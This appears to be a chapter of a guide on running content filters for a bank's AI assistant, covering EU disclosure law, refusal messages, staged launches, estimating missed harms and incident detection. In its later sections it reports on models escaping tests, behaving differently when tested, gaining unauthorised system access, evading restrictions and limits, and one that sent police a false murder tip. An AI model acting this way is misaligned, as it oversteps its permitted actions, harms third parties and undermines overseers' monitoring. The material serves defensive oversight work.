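The EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose some AI-generated content. Its Article 50 divides the duty between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it:

| Who | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, sound or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial | The system only assists with standard editing |
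| Deployer that publishes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | Art and satire need only a less intrusive notice |
| Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public about matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote it | A person reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An agreement that EU lawmakers reached in May gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. It also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

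If the bank serves EU customers, its assistant should identify itself as AI at the start of each conversation, and the bank's lawyers should find out whether the bank or its supplier has to mark the text as AI-generated. A screenshot may remove a mark, and a mark can't undo the harm to a woman whose sexualised picture is already circulating. Fraudsters will also use tools that add no marks, so the bank can't treat an unmarked photograph of a passport as genuine.

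## Choosing the response, launching and monitoring

When a detector flags something, the bank's software can respond in at least seven ways. The choice depends on the severity of the content, the detector's confidence and how badly the response would affect an innocent customer.

| Response | Example at the bank | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records a rude message and answers as usual | Almost nothing |
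| Warn | Adds a fraud warning to an answer about paying someone new | Less attention to the next warning |
| Rewrite | Masks a card number, or redrafts an answer without its recommendation | Possibly a detail the customer needed |
| Answer partially | Gives a fund's charges but not a view on selling it | Part of the answer |
| Block | Withholds the answer and shows a fixed message | The whole answer, and often a phone call |
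| Hand to a person | Passes the conversation to staff | Staff time and a wait |
| Suspend the account | Cuts the customer off from the assistant | All use of the assistant until someone reviews the case |

Hosted filters supply only some of these responses, so the bank has to build the rest. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an undated page, lists blocking, masking and detecting, and masking works only with the private-data filters. Rewriting needs the most care because it can introduce a new error, so the software should run the output filter again on the new draft.

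A reasonable starting point for the bank is:

| Severity | Detector is unsure | Detector is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, such as an insult | Log | Warn |
| Serious, such as unsuitable investment advice | Answer partially or rewrite | Block and offer an alternative |
| Grave, such as giving an address to an abuser | Withhold the detail and hand to a person | Block and alert staff at once |

Messages about suicide are an exception because they need a supportive reply at every level of confidence. The table doesn't include suspension because a single message rarely justifies it. A member of staff should read the conversations before the bank suspends a customer, and the suspension should apply only to the assistant, because the customer still needs access to their money.

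The software can also combine responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The bank could treat a suspected fraudulent payment the same way.

### What a blocked customer reads

Suppose a customer asks whether to sell a fund that has fallen, and the output filter blocks the assistant's recommendation. The bank could show either of these messages:

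| | Message |
|---|---|
| Bad | "Your request violates our content policy and has been blocked." |
| Good | "I can't advise you on whether to sell this fund. I can show you its charges and past performance, or book you a call with an adviser. If I've misunderstood, choose 'Ask a person' and quote reference 48213." |

The bad message is untrue, because the customer's question broke no rule, and it gives the customer no next step. The good message names the subject, offers something the assistant can do and provides a way to appeal. The reference number lets staff find the log entry.

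A good refusal message doesn't mention the detector, its score or the phrase that triggered it, because an attacker could use those details to adjust the next attempt. If the filter flags a possible prompt injection, the message should be even vaguer, such as "I can't help with that, but I can answer questions about your accounts."

The bank should count how many customers appeal and how often staff reverse the block. Reversals help it find false alarms, but there will be more false alarms than reversals, because many customers will give up or phone instead of appealing.

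### Launching in stages

The bank should first run a new guardrail in observe-only mode, as Anthropic did for a month with its classifiers. Amazon calls this detect mode, and Microsoft calls it annotating. In Amazon's example, a violence filter set to High detects violent content with low confidence, records it and takes no action.

Because Bedrock records the confidence of each detection, a single run at the High setting shows how many messages each setting would block. Suppose that over two weeks the violence filter flags 900 messages with low confidence, 110 with medium and 40 with high. The High setting would have blocked all 1,050, Medium 150 and Low 40. Microsoft's annotations allow the same calculation for severity because they include the severity level even when the customer has turned blocking off.

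Tests before launch can't replace this step, partly because models may behave differently in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acted as agents in safety tests and in similar situations in live use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The bank's tests might therefore exaggerate how often its assistant attempts something unsafe, but the bank shouldn't count on that, because another model or task could have the opposite gap.

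Because observe-only mode stops nothing, the bank should enforce its payment limits and its blocks on grave harms from the first day, and keep any older filter running until the new one replaces it. For the other rules, the launch could go as follows, with criteria that the bank would adjust to its own costs:

| Stage | What the bank does | It moves on if | It turns back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only, for two weeks | Records verdicts on all traffic | Fewer than one message in 1,000 goes unchecked | Checks fail more often, or delay answers by over half a second |
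| Review | Staff read 400 flagged messages and a random sample of unflagged ones | The filter flags at most 1% of harmless messages, and estimated misses are within the rule's limit | Either figure is too high, so staff revise the rule or threshold and observe again |
| Block for 5% of customers, for two weeks | Keeps observing the other 95% | Follow-up phone calls rise by less than one percentage point | Calls rise by more, or the filter blocks a customer in crisis |
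| Block for everyone | Continues to review samples each week | This is the last stage | Flags double in a day and staff can't explain why |

The third stage measures how customers react to being blocked, which observe-only mode can't show. If conversations average five messages, the 5% of customers in this stage have about 14,000 conversations in two weeks. If 4% of conversations normally lead to a phone call, the 95% margin of error for this group is about 0.3 percentage points, so a one-point rise would be clear. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that rise would mean that about one needless block in five led to a call. This stage provides little information about misses, because the group sends only about five harmful messages a day.

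The software should choose the 5% by customer, not by message, because otherwise a customer could get past a block by resending the message. In Foundry, the software could do this by naming the blocking guardrail in some customers' requests and the annotating one in the rest. A new guardrail takes effect as soon as staff assign it to a model, so Microsoft advises trying it first on a model that customers don't use.

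How the bank should roll back a change depends on the type of error. If the filter blocks too many harmless messages, the bank can return the rule responsible to observe-only mode. If the filter misses too many harmful messages, observe-only mode would let even more through, so the bank should restrict the feature instead, for instance by having staff answer all questions about investments. The bank should decide in advance who can make either change at night without a meeting.

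### Estimating what the filter missed

Many companies review only the messages their filters flag, so they can't tell how many harmful messages the filters miss. At the bank, staff would find that 90 of the 1,089 messages flagged each day were harmful, whether the filter had missed ten harmful messages or a thousand. They might even favour a higher threshold, because a larger share of the flags would be correct and nobody would notice the extra misses.

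To estimate misses, staff have to read a random sample of unflagged messages. The filter lets through 98,911 messages a day. Suppose staff read 30,000 of these, drawn at random over a month, and find three harmful ones:

misses per day = 98,911 × 3 / 30,000 ≈ 10

The miss rate is then 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. Because this estimate rests on only three misses, the exact 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 29 misses a day, or a miss rate between 2% and 24%. Reading the messages would take 83 hours, even at ten seconds each.

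The bank can reduce the work by sampling suspicious messages more heavily. It divides the month's unflagged messages by score, then multiplies the harmful messages found in each group by the group's size and divides by the number read:

| Group | Messages in the month | Read | Harmful | Estimated misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 60,000 | 3,000 | 9 | 6 |
| All others | 2,907,330 | 3,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 97 |

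This takes about 17 hours and gives a better estimate for borderline messages. But it leaves a lot of uncertainty about messages the detector scored as safe, including those written by people who know how to avoid it. The bank should keep reading some low-scoring messages every month and combine the results. After ten months with no harmful messages found, the upper limit would fall from 97 to about 10 a day, provided neither the filter nor the traffic had changed much.

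A selective search can miss serious incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

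Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier search provided, but Claude could not find incidents in transcripts that the scan had not selected. Reading a random sample of those transcripts would not have helped much, because an event that occurs once in many millions of transcripts will almost never appear in a sample small enough for people to read.

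### Patterns across conversations

Repeated blocks can reveal an account that is probing the filters. *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, from the log-search software company Elastic, describes a rule for Bedrock's logs. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the past hour and raises an alert if one user has more than five high-confidence blocks. Staff should then check the user's other alerts from the past 48 hours, read the last day's prompts and responses, and find out whether the user is a colleague testing the filters. Elastic recommends disabling or limiting the account during the investigation.

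The bank would have to adapt this rule:

- The rule counts only blocks, but five of the bank's filters on customers' messages detect without blocking. The bank should count those detections too.
- A patient attacker could trigger five blocks an hour, or 120 a day, without an alert. A second rule could look for 15 blocks in a week.
- The rule counts categories, not messages. Three messages that each count as both hate and insults would set it off.
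- If the bank's software calls Bedrock under one shared identity, the log may treat all customers as a single user. The bank needs to record its own customer number with each call.

An alert should lead to a review, not an automatic suspension. A customer whose harmless question is blocked will often rephrase it and be blocked again, so false alarms from one customer are not independent. For example, six blocks in an hour might come from a customer trying to report a threat.

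The model's provider may also monitor for abuse. An Anthropic employee named Klein told CyberScoop that the company looks at many prompts and answers together, because a single cybersecurity prompt could be innocent or malicious. Klein said Anthropic had identified a Chinese operation this way, with classifiers finding suspicious activity and investigators using Claude to examine it. Unlike the bank, a provider can notice the same attack on several companies. But it may be unable to tell the bank's customers apart, so the bank shouldn't expect it to find one abusive customer.

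A zero-retention contract limits this monitoring further, because the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) notes that major AI platforms offer this option, and others that restrict human review. Automated systems may still check each message during processing, but nobody at the provider can later retrieve it, compare it with the customer's next conversation or use it to help investigate an incident. The bank's own log then becomes the only record. This is a reasonable trade-off for confidentiality if the bank keeps good logs, but if it has turned them off too, nobody can investigate.

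### Checking verdicts without reading the messages

Staff can't label a sample of messages if privacy rules prevent them from reading any. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether a second model could estimate which of a guardrail's verdicts were correct. They ran three open guard models on 13 public collections of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, and recorded where each was right. They then gave GPT-5.4 a text, the guardrail's verdict and ten labelled examples, and asked whether the verdict was correct. The examples always came from different collections than the text, to imitate live traffic the evaluator had never encountered.

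They also tried a stricter arrangement in which even the evaluator could not read the text. It received a fingerprint of 3,072 ones and zeros that roughly represents the text's meaning, with random noise added to protect privacy. A small classifier used the fingerprint and the verdict to judge whether the guardrail was right.

| Guardrail | False alarms | Misses | Correct verdicts | Accuracy of best evaluator with text | Accuracy of evaluator with fingerprint |
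|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 10% | 59% | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7% | 46% | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 6% | 49% | 69% | 83% | 72% |

An evaluator that always accepted the guardrail's verdict would get the score in the "correct verdicts" column. The best evaluators scored much higher than this when they had the text, but fingerprints added almost nothing.

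These gains would probably not carry over to the bank. The guardrails made many errors on the test collections, whereas the bank's input filter is wrong on only about 1% of its traffic, mostly through false alarms. An evaluator that was right 83% of the time would wrongly dispute thousands of the filter's correct verdicts a day. Even the two best evaluators did not improve Granite Guardian's results on the one collection that contained only harmless text, which is the most similar to a bank's traffic.

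The scores are more useful for ranking verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues trained smaller models to estimate the probability that each verdict was correct, then kept only the most probable ones. The guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of all items, but the best rankings could select 24% to 36% of the verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%. The probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average, so the bank couldn't average them to estimate its filter's accuracy. But it could use the ranking to send the most doubtful verdicts to a stronger detector.

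### How long a mistake goes unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages during an automated test. The model filled in a form on a police website and presented itself as someone who might have information about the case.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". A deny-by-default list would have blocked the form submission.

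The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it and shuts down the process | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes a report | 9 October | 83 |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

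Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw, got round a restriction on paid data and used link-shortening services to evade a limit. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, though in the police case the department's spam marking limited the harm, not Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic has since turned off internet access for internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

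A company should measure its time to detection, which runs from the first harmful event until someone recognises it. When a bank's assistant quotes a wrong fee to 50 customers a day, the fault affects about 50 people if staff find it the next day and 3,600 if they find it after 72 days. The bank should also record how long it takes to stop the fault and to tell the people affected, since each delay has a different remedy.

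The average detection time for past incidents will look too good because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. To correct for this, staff can plant test cases. Once a week, at a random time, a test account makes the assistant produce something forbidden but harmless, and the bank measures how long an alert takes to reach someone who can act. If three of 20 planted cases never produce an alert, the bank should report those three as well as the average time for the other 17.

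### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who wants to know whether the bank set up its guardrails well can start with these records:

| Subject | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Current rules with examples, owners and review dates | The rules repeat the vendor's category names |
| Settings | A dated history of detectors, prompts and thresholds, with the person who approved each change | The bank can show only today's settings |
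| Error rates | Misses and false alarms for each rule, language and customer group, with sample sizes | One accuracy figure for the whole system, or reviews of flagged messages only |
| Appeals | The number of appeals, time to a decision and share reversed | No appeals, which may mean that customers can't find the button |
| Incidents | When each one began, when staff found it, when they stopped it and when they told those affected | Records that begin on the day of discovery |
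| Retesting | Results from before each change of model, filter or system prompt | Test results that are older than the current model |

A reviewer can check the retesting by comparing the dates of the tests with the dates in the settings history.

The reviewer should also pick a few blocked messages from the previous month and ask staff to reconstruct which rule and guardrail version applied to each, what score the detector gave, what the customer saw and whether anyone appealed. A separate test should include a few messages that the filter let through, because a bank may keep records only of the messages it blocked.
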